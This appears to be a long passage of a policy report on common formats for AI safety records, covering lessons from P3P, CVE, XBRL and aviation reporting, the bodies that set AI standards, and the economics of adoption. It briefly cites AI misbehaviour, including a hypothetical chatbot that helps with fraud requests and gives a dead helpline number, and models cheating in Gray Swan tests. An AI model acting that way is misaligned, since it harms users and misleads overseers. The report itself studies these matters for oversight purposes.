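P3P was meant to save people from reading privacy policies. A website would describe what it did with personal data in a machine-readable file, and the visitor's browser would compare the file with the visitor's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, completed P3P in 2002. Its members and volunteers paid for the design, and each website paid for writing its own policy.

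P3P had some value when its information was accurate. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which shoppers saw privacy ratings based on P3P next to their search results. They tended to buy from sites with better ratings, even at slightly higher prices.

The main pressure to adopt P3P came from Microsoft. By default, its Internet Explorer 6 browser blocked many cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, unless they came with an acceptable "compact policy", a string of short codes that each stood for a privacy practice. Websites therefore had a strong reason to send a string the browser would accept, but much less reason to make it accurate, since the browser couldn't check what a company did with the data.

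In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that people had recommended online as a way to avoid cookie blocking, and 98% of the invalid policies got their cookies past the browser's default settings. The study looked only for policies that were incomplete or contradicted themselves, so it would have missed a false policy that was complete and consistent.

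Internet Explorer looked for codes that described bad practices and ignored codes it didn't recognise, as the P3P specification required. A policy made up entirely of unrecognised codes therefore passed. Google's included a statement in plain English that it was not a P3P policy. Google argued that the format was out of date and couldn't describe modern services, which was partly true. But the browser couldn't distinguish a site that openly declined to use P3P from one that promised good practices.

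Other leading browsers never offered comparable support, and Microsoft dropped P3P in Windows 10. W3C declared the format obsolete in 2018. P3P had a detailed schema and the backing of a respected standards body and a powerful company, but websites faced only a little pressure to fill in the record and almost none to do so truthfully. This may have left users worse off than having no record.

### Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

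The best-known aviation scheme depends more on who receives the reports than on the reporting form. US pilots and other staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish anyone and removes identifying details, and the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

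Confidentiality wasn't enough to attract most US railway companies. Their regulator copied aviation's scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Some left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the regulator involving the industry early. They doubt that AI would be as easy, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI companies also have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some other aviation schemes.

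Wei and Heim's nine industries are a useful check on the cases here. They include drug safety and software security but not company accounts or web privacy, because the study was about incident reporting. Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting systems, so their sample can't show how often such systems fail. The choice of CVE, XBRL, E2B and P3P has a similar bias. People have studied these formats because they became important or failed publicly, while a format abandoned in committee leaves little to study.

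Some reporting systems in the nine industries work without a common form. Pesticide reports pass through poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government departments. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that accepts many kinds of accident report and forwards each to the right agency. Aviation combines reports from more than 10 systems to track collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and one study estimated that 91% of these collisions are reported. Sorting and combining reports can therefore partly replace a common format, at least where somebody is willing to do it.

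### What separated success from failure

The success of these formats seems to have depended more on what happens to a wrong record than on compulsion. CVE succeeded without a legal mandate, XBRL needed one, and Microsoft's pressure on websites led many of them to publish false P3P policies.

| Format | Who writes the record | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Software companies, researchers and others | Users may complain, and other organisations may correct it |
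| XBRL at the SEC | Listed companies | Early filings with errors often went through |
| XBRL at the bank regulators | Banks | The bank must fix or explain it before filing |
| E2B | Mostly drug companies | The receiving system can reject a badly formed report, but not a poor choice of term |
| P3P | Websites | The browser often accepted the cookie anyway |

Automatic checks can catch a total that doesn't add up, but not a false privacy promise or a misleading term like "emotional lability". Catching those takes a person with access to the underlying facts and a reason to look. An AI safety record would need both automatic checks and human review.

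It also helps if people agree on what the terms mean before they design the format. XBRL's tags refer to accounting rules that are decades older. CVE avoided most arguments about meaning by giving each flaw a name and little else. CVSS rates how severe each flaw is, which is harder, and raters still disagree about the scores. Refusal categories and risk thresholds are more like CVSS's scores than CVE's names, so a project that began with shared names for models, tests and flaws would have a better chance of success than one that began with a shared scale of danger.

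Upkeep also tends to cost more as more people use a common format. The NVD fell behind because more people submitted flaws while its staff and funding didn't keep pace. MedDRA's subscription model looks like the safest of the four, but it depends on an industry with large revenues and a legal duty to report. The AI industry has large revenues, but in most places its legal duty to report is narrow.

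### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A typical CVE record describes a mistake in specific code. The maker can reproduce it, correct it and announce which version is safe. Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI security flaws differ so much from such mistakes that simply reusing the existing methods is "doomed to fail".

They argue in part that many attacks work on almost any model, so a CVE-style list of flaws would mostly repeat what people already know. They would rather record which attacks criminals actually use, and on what kind of system. This objection is weaker for flaws that people don't already know about, such as Heron's dead helpline number.

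Reproducing the flaw is a more general problem, because the same question can get a good answer one minute and a bad one the next. Heron gave the dead number in 14 of 40 conversations, or 35%. If Northlake's staff try the question five times, the chance that they never see the mistake is

0.65⁵ ≈ 12%

They might then close a correct report. For a flaw that appears in only 2% of conversations, they would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Proving that a fix worked takes at least as many. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and attacks and found that seven offered machine-readable data, but only three contained incidents that others could reproduce.

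Assigning the flaw to a version is difficult too. Users of a chatbot often can't see which model answered them, and the cause may lie in the training data, in a model that another company supplied or in the product around it. Bieringer and colleagues recommend exact identifiers that the person reporting the flaw can see. The NVD's experience suggests this will take a lot of work, since naming products and versions was the slowest part of its work even for ordinary software.

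Companies may also be unable to share the evidence. A researcher can usually show the faulty lines of a program, but a developer may treat the whole model and its training data as trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the same weakness on a public model instead. That works if the researcher has identified the cause, but this may be impossible to prove for a language model.

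## The bodies that write AI safety standards

If AI flaws don't fit existing software formats, somebody has to write new ones, settle disagreements about their fields and keep them up to date. A specification, a written set of technical rules, becomes a standard when a recognised body approves and publishes it. Formal standards organisations, industry groups and government institutes all do this for AI.

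The main formal body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is its European counterpart. In the US, NIST has a small AI centre, now called CAISI.

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | Typical time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, which send experts | Countries, with one vote each | About 3 years | None, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
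| JTC 21 | National standards bodies from 34 European countries | Countries, with more weight for larger ones | About 3 years | Some standards give a legal presumption of compliance |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and individual researchers | Working groups, under a board | About a year | None |
| C2PA | Technology, camera and media companies | Members, led by a steering committee | About a year for the first version | None of its own |
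| Linux Foundation projects | Paying member companies, and usually anyone who wants to contribute | Each project's maintainers or technical committee | Months to years | None |
| NIST and CAISSI | Government staff, with comments from the public | The agency | Months to about 2 years | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff, working with developers | The institute | Months | Voluntary |

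### How countries vote on an international standard

An ISO standard goes through roughly five steps:

1. A country or committee proposes a project. Two-thirds of the countries that vote must support it, and several must promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes drafts until the committee broadly agrees.
3. Countries vote on the draft over 12 weeks and send comments.
4. If the experts then make technical changes, countries vote again over eight weeks.
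5. ISO publishes the standard and reviews it at least every five years.

In step 3, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 40 countries vote 29 to 11 with no abstentions, the 72.5% in favour is more than two-thirds, but the draft fails because 27.5% voted against it. It would need at least 30 votes in favour to pass.

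These rules make it hard to pass a standard that many countries dislike, but they also slow the process. By comparison, Every Eval Ever's schema went from launch to version 0.2.2 in about four months. A three-year procedure suits terms whose meanings will stay the same for that long, but the meanings of "agent" and "refusal" may change sooner.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. If Northlake were certified under it, the bank would know that an auditor had checked whether Northlake has procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems, but would learn nothing about Heron's 4%.

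### Specifications from industry groups

Industry groups are faster. C2PA formed in February 2021 and published its first specification in January 2022. MLCommons announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023 and released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024.

A group can also submit a finished specification to ISO and IEC, whose member countries then vote on it without rewriting it. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format for software inventories, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. The formal standard can quickly fall behind the specification, though. The 2021 edition corresponds to SPDX 2.2.1, which had no AI profile, so a customer who insisted on that edition would have received a format without fields for AI models.

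Specifications from industry groups have no legal force by themselves, but they can gain some if a law refers to them. California's labelling law does this loosely, with the phrase "widely adopted specifications". A company that helped write such a specification has therefore helped decide what the law requires.

### A European standard from request to draft

In the EU, the link between standards and law is much more direct. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless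 they have evidence that it doesn't.

Suppose a supplier uses Heron to build a tool that decides who gets a loan, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The supplier could legally ignore the standards and prove in some other way that it complies, but that would probably need more lawyers and carry more risk.

One of these standards is prEN 18286, a draft on quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents, among other things.

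| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics by the end of April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| October 2025 | prEN 18286 went out for public comment and a national vote, known as an enquiry |
| January 2026 | The enquiry closed |
| Late 2026 | Target date for the finished standards |

The draft reached its enquiry 29 months after the request and six months after the original deadline, partly because work began before the EU had settled the text of the law. JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that sells in Europe may therefore need two overlapping management systems.

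In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure by allowing publication straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote, and by giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. This saves months, but people outside those groups have fewer chances to object. Even after publication, following a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and listed it.

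Because the standards were late, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity.

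Even if prEN 18286 were on time, it would do little for interoperability. It covers whether a supplier has a procedure for reporting incidents, not which fields the reports contain, so two suppliers could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's records.

### The US centre and its new name

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It changed its name again between June and October 2026, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Anyone who collects test results now has to know that CAISI and CAISSI are the same evaluator.

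According to NIST, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. That last aim makes it hard for other countries to regard a format hosted by the centre as neutral.

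The centre has few resources for all this. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs both organisations. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

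Control has also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior officials would transfer there. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect the findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money.

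CAISSI still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, which is how much AI help improves what people can do. It has also published key practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. NIST has a consortium with six task groups on how to measure and evaluate AI, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data reserved for that purpose. This work could make tests more comparable, but guidance on good practice doesn't define data fields that software can read.

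In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The UK plan for best practice

The UK's prime minister promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its role three weeks later. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers on the most urgent practices, which could later inform formal standards.

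AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements, and it would struggle to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and organisations abroad use its software. But because it needs companies' permission to test their models, it has some reason not to recommend a record they would hate to fill in.

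The UK plan could lead to an international standard in stages. The institute would first agree a practice with a few developers. The international network of government evaluators might then adopt it, and a country could propose it to SC 42. The early stages have already partly worked once. UK AISI reports that the network's July guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2. That guidance is for people who run tests, and nobody has yet turned it into a schema.

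### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own AI standards body. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the idea became public on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body like FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

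Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The companies had first wanted the government involved. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before it got further involved, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's summary of a report by The Information.

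The same summary gives the Authority four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for auditors

Incident reporting is the most relevant of these to interoperability. If the three companies used the same fields for the same kinds of event, engineers could directly compare incidents across companies, which no current scheme allows. But the Authority might equally produce a rule such as "report within four days" and let each company choose the form of its reports.

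The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should run tests itself, since some members doubted that CAISSI had the resources for increasingly complex ones. It also hadn't settled how the two would divide the work, who could join or how to define a frontier model. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Her appointment could complicate METR's role, because METR also reviews these companies' risk reports.

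The comparison with FINRA is generous to the Authority. Most US brokerage firms must belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the SEC, supervises it. Stan reports that nobody has said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Without compulsory membership, the power to fine members or a government supervisor, it would be more like the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies helped found. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies necessarily solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones in response to public worry.

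By early December the companies hadn't announced a launch. The government around the Authority has changed more than the plan has, as CAISSI's officials have moved closer to the White House. Trump has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

### OpenAI's position on shared standards

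OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger US centre, safety frameworks that are compatible across countries and trusted channels for sharing findings about risk. The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, and to produce evidence that other organisations can reuse.

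This is closer to interoperability than most of the work above. If an assessor checked Heron against Appia's criteria, the bank and a regulator could both use the result instead of each commissioning their own assessment. Sharing the result would work only if Appia's specifications say exactly what the assessor has to record. A result that records only that Heron passed can be reused, but it doesn't help a bank whose needs differ from the assessor's.

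OpenAI also lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. These are largely the details that most public test results leave out. OpenAI could show how serious it is by publishing these details for its own models in a shared schema.

### Which body covers which record

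The table separates data formats, which specify where software can find each fact, from management and process standards, which describe how people should do the work. Some of the formats come from projects that no standards body has approved.

| Record | Data format | Management, process or testing guidance | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | SPDX (Linux Foundation), CycloneDX (Ecma), the EU's form | ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 | Several formats, with little room for safety arguments |
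| Evaluation results | Every Eval Ever, a research project | NIST, the international network, MLCommons, Frontier Model Forum | Much advice on testing, but no formal standard for the record |
| Risk thresholds | None | Frontier Model Forum reports | No common fields or definitions |
| Flaw reports | FLARE-AI, a research project; CVE for software flaws | CERT/CC's coordination | Flaws that aren't security problems have no established home |
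| Incident reports | The OECD framework | SAFE draft, CAISSI, state and EU rules, perhaps the Standards Authority | Many schemes with different fields |
| AI labels | C2PA, IPTC, China's national standard | The EU's voluntary code | Competing formats |
| Refusal categories | None for complete refusal records | MLCommons' harm categories | No shared fields for the degree of help or the reason |

Most formal work is in the third column. This is understandable, because a procedure for managing risk can apply to a hospital, a bank and an AI company, and auditors already know how to check one. A schema for fraud tests is narrower and goes out of date sooner. But as a result, Northlake could satisfy several respected standards and still publish its 4% in a chart.

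Incident reporting has the opposite problem, because too many groups are working on it. The OECD, SAFE, California, New York, the EU and the Standards Authority could each end up with a separate format. A US executive order from June adds another channel by providing for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities (ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026)).

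### Expertise and the risk of capture

Developers have a strong claim to help write AI safety standards because they have the logs, the internal models and many of the people who understand them. Without developers, a committee might well require records to include a temperature setting even for models that don't have one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on developers' expertise while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

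The companies that a standard should constrain could end up controlling it, a danger known as capture. Wallstreetcn reports fears that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might struggle to take part in writing its rules. Meta and many open-model developers aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the rules could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.

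Industry capture matters less when a standards body sets a format than when it sets a threshold or a test, because a company can gain little from how dates are written. But a committee of developers also decides which fields are compulsory, and each company has an interest in making optional the fields that would reveal its least flattering facts, such as whether a safety filter was on during a test.

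Companies also have influence in formal standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The people who attend the meetings draft the text that countries vote on. Small firms and charities can usually join through their national standards body, though few can spare someone for three years of meetings. OpenAI lists nine standards groups and similar forums that it takes part in.

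Cost is another obstacle, since ISO charges for most of its standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public should have free access to a group of harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Industry specifications such as SPDX and C2PA have the advantage of being free to read, even if large companies pay for the work.

China has a vote in SC 42, but it isn't in the international network of government evaluators, and the founders of the Standards Authority are all American. A format from the network or the Authority could spread widely without suiting Chinese developers, who already have to follow a national standard for AI labels. SC 42 is the most natural place for a format that both China and the United States might accept, but it is among the slowest of these bodies.

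There is a case for not standardising everything yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and reports that leading developers' practices often conflict with established risk management. A formal standard for dangerous capabilities could preserve today's mistakes for years. Standard fields for model names, test settings and dates carry much less of that risk. An industry group could publish these fields within a year, with drafts open to outsiders, and offer them to SC 42 once people had used them.

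## Why developers adopt or avoid common formats

A standards body can publish a format, but each developer decides whether to use it. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1980s, mostly for products such as telephones and computers, which are worth more to each user if other people have compatible ones. Safety records are a little like these products, because a developer such as Northlake gains little from using a common set of fields until some of its competitors use them too.

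### Why large companies resist compatibility

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled competing companies whose buyers are willing to pay a basic amount for a product, plus an amount that grows with the number of people in its network. Products share a network only if they are compatible.

Suppose a large company sells 10 units and a small one sells 2, and their products are incompatible. Without any network benefit, the most any buyer would pay is 10. The network benefit is 12 for the large company's buyers and 4 for the small company's. If the products were compatible, each company would sell 8 units, and the network benefit would be 14 for all 16 buyers. In the model, a company's price equals its sales, so its profit is its sales squared.

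| | Incompatible | Compatible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's profit | 100 | 64 | −36 |
| Small company's profit | 4 | 64 | +60 |
| Buyers' surplus (value to buyers minus the price) | 72 | 128 | +56 |
| Total | 176 | 256 | +80 |

Compatibility hurts a large company because buyers no longer have to choose it to get the bigger network. Katz and Shapiro conclude that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small or little-known companies tend to favour it, sometimes even when it does society more harm than good.

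The table leaves out the cost of making the products compatible. If that cost were 30, the two companies would refuse to pay it, because most of the benefit goes to buyers and the companies' joint gain is only 24. Society would then miss out on a net gain of 50.

The outcome also depends on how the products become compatible. Any company can veto a joint standard, so the large one would probably do so unless the small one paid it more than 36. But a company can build an adapter alone, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its computers run IBM software. Batzner and colleagues' converter for safety records is a kind of adapter, and they wrote it without needing every developer's agreement, though a converter is useless if a developer keeps its records private.

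*The Economics of Networks* explains that a company gains from compatibility if the network benefit is strong, the group it joins is large and competition doesn't increase much. This model fits safety records only loosely. The network benefit is probably weak, since few customers would choose Heron just because its test results are in a popular format. The extra competition could be considerable, because if Northlake is known for safety, a start-up that publishes the same fields can show that its chatbot is just as safe. Even a developer with excellent results might therefore prefer its own format, though this is conjecture.

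### The critical number of adopters

A simpler model is enough to show why a useful format can fail to spread. A developer gains from adopting it if

s + b·n > c

Here s is the private benefit, such as tidier internal records, b is the benefit per other adopter, n is the number of other adopters, and c is the cost. Adoption starts to pay once n passes the critical number:

n* = (c − s) / b

Suppose that adopting a common format costs each of 12 developers $50,000 a year and brings it $20,000 in benefits, plus $5,000 for every other developer that adopts. Northlake, one of the 12, would break even if six others adopted and gain if at least seven did. If all 12 adopt, each gains $25,000 a year and has no reason to leave. A developer that adopted alone would lose $30,000 a year, so no developer goes first.

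| Change | s | b | c | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 6 |
| A free converter saves $20,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | 2 |
| A customer pays $25,000 more for records in the format | $45,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Both | $45,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | Below 0, so the developer adopts alone |

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that companies will all switch to a better standard if each wants to and knows that the others do too. If they are unsure about each other, each may wait for another to go first. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added that early adopters bear more than their share of the costs while the old and new standards are incompatible. Companies can also switch too quickly and leave users of the old standard stranded.

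Developers could avoid waiting for one another if each promised to adopt the format once seven others had signed the same promise, so none would risk being first. Anthropic seems to think in a similar way about slowing development, a much bigger step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's securities filing to mean that it will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

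In the model, only adopters benefit from other companies' records. But if those records are public, Northlake can read them without publishing its own. If a company that stays out still gets half the benefit, adopting adds only $2,500 per other adopter, and the critical number of other adopters rises to 12. There are only 11 other developers, so nobody adopts.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule to prevent this. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others, while governments and independent experts would have their own access. The rule suits confidential flaw and incident reports better than test results, which the bank also needs but would not receive because it has nothing to contribute.

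### When comparable results hurt a developer

So far, every developer gains if enough others adopt. The table below gives the payoffs, in thousands of dollars a year, for the same situation with only two developers. Northlake's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Plover's developer adopts | Plover's developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlake adopts** | 30, 30 | −10, 0 |
| **Northlake stays out** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

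Both companies want to adopt if the other does, so they mainly need to trust each other. A meeting might be enough.

Now suppose Heron helps with 4% of fraud requests and Plover with 12%. Once both results are reported in the same fields, customers notice the difference and move $50,000 of business to Northlake.

| | Plover's developer adopts | Plover's developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlake adopts** | 80, −20 | −10, 0 |
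| **Northlake stays out** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Plover's developer now does better by not adopting the common format, whatever Northlake does. Northlake can predict this, so it doesn't adopt the format either. Joint adoption would still be worth $60,000 to the two companies together, but a meeting wouldn't be enough to bring it about, because Northlake would have to pay its rival more than $20,000 before the rival would publish an embarrassing result.

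Customers could change the outcome. If staying out cost each company $25,000 in lost contracts, both would adopt, since even Plover's developer would lose only $20,000 by adopting. Customers could also assume the worst about missing results. If the bank treated every blank as 20%, Plover's developer would look better by publishing its 12%, but the bank can do this only if it knows that a result should exist.

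The conflict is also weaker if companies agree on the format before they know their results. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's cheating tests, so a developer may not know whether its next model will look good or bad. Some records, such as labels on AI-generated content, don't rank developers because they don't show whether a model is safe. That may be one reason OpenAI could accept a rival's watermark.

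### Reasons to adopt

The best-documented reason for AI companies to cooperate is a shared threat. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about adversarial distillation, which means using a competitor's model, against its terms of service, to generate many answers and training another model on them. Reporting an attack doesn't make the victim's model look unsafe, so this case is closer to the first payoff table than the second. It is evidence that rivals will share information, but not that they will adopt a public format.

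Legal duties also seem to encourage developers to adopt common formats, since 82 companies have joined the voluntary code that supports the EU's labelling rules. Some might have joined anyway, and the law's effect on other kinds of record is less clear. The EU's documentation form is also based on a legal duty, but a company can complete it without giving any safety test results.

The argument that procurement terms would push developers to adopt common formats is mostly conjecture. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers receive much of the gain from compatibility, so they have good reason to demand it. A bank that copies figures from ten suppliers' PDFs could require records in a shared format in its next contract. A developer such as Northlake might ignore one bank but would find it harder to ignore a large government buyer.

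Saving time on reporting gives developers only a limited incentive to adopt common formats. A single form for reporting flaws, like FLARE-AI's, mainly saves researchers time, while developers have to connect a new channel to their own systems. Developers could save time on incident reports if California, New York and the EU used the same fields, but probably not much, because events serious enough to meet those legal thresholds should be rare. A common format for customers' questionnaires may save more time, because developers could receive hundreds of them, but both of these estimates are conjecture.

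### Reasons to stay out

Companies worry about liability because a frank record can be used as evidence against them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. SAFE's draft offers no safe harbour from these risks, although one of its contributors reported little resistance.

A lawsuit from September 2026 gives company lawyers a reason for caution. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The complaint treats Anthropic's statement that some safety conversations would need a legal waiver as evidence that the companies understood the risk. *Lawsuit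 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

These are only allegations, and they concern a slowdown rather than a record format. Still, a lawyer who has read the complaint may advise developers to write less. Machine-readable records could add to this concern because a claimant's software could search thousands of them, although a language model can also search PDFs without a common schema.

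Trade secrets are an obstacle to sharing some fields in a safety record, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details of development only to governments, but they admit that such details overlap with safety information. For instance, a new alignment technique can make a model both safer and more useful, so describing it may also help a competitor build a better product. A date, a model name or the number of test questions rarely raises this problem.

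The engineering cost of adopting a common format is mostly unknown. Katz and Shapiro count the cost of negotiating a standard as well as the cost of redesigning the product, and for safety records, negotiation may well cost more. For example, if Northlake already uses Inspect AI, it can use an existing converter for its test logs, but its staff might then spend much longer agreeing with other developers on what counts as a refusal.

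A developer also gives up some control when it adopts someone else's format. It can no longer choose which figure appears first, rename a category after a bad result or drop a field that has become awkward. Developers can hide results on their Hugging Face pages but can't remove them from Every Eval Ever, so they might prefer Hugging Face. This motive is conjecture too, since companies have little reason to admit it.

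### Whether competition law prevents a common format

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and AI companies often cite it as a reason for not cooperating on safety. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine whether AI labs can work together on safety standards.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the strongest evidence that competition law discourages collaboration between developers. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of competition law, had not discussed how to counter it at all. A company can ask the authorities for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months. The article was written by people who had helped to shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest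 in the problem looking serious, but the testimony supports them.

The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, Perlman's *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* reported that the agencies planned to replace them. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that the lack of guidelines hurts start-ups most, because they can't afford a legal analysis of every joint project. The argument is reasonable, though a16z has an interest in it as an investor in start-ups.

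Much of the current debate is about AI companies agreeing to slow development together, which is far riskier than agreeing on a common format. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked for a broad antitrust exemption to do this. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in asking for more safety rules and an exemption at the same time.

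The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

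An agreement to record the filter setting in the same field doesn't limit what anyone sells or when, so it should carry much less risk under competition law than an agreement on a threshold for release, especially if outsiders can join the discussions and read the result. Developers may be right to involve lawyers in a format project, but competition law is a poor reason to refuse to take part.

### Immature methods, small developers and box-ticking

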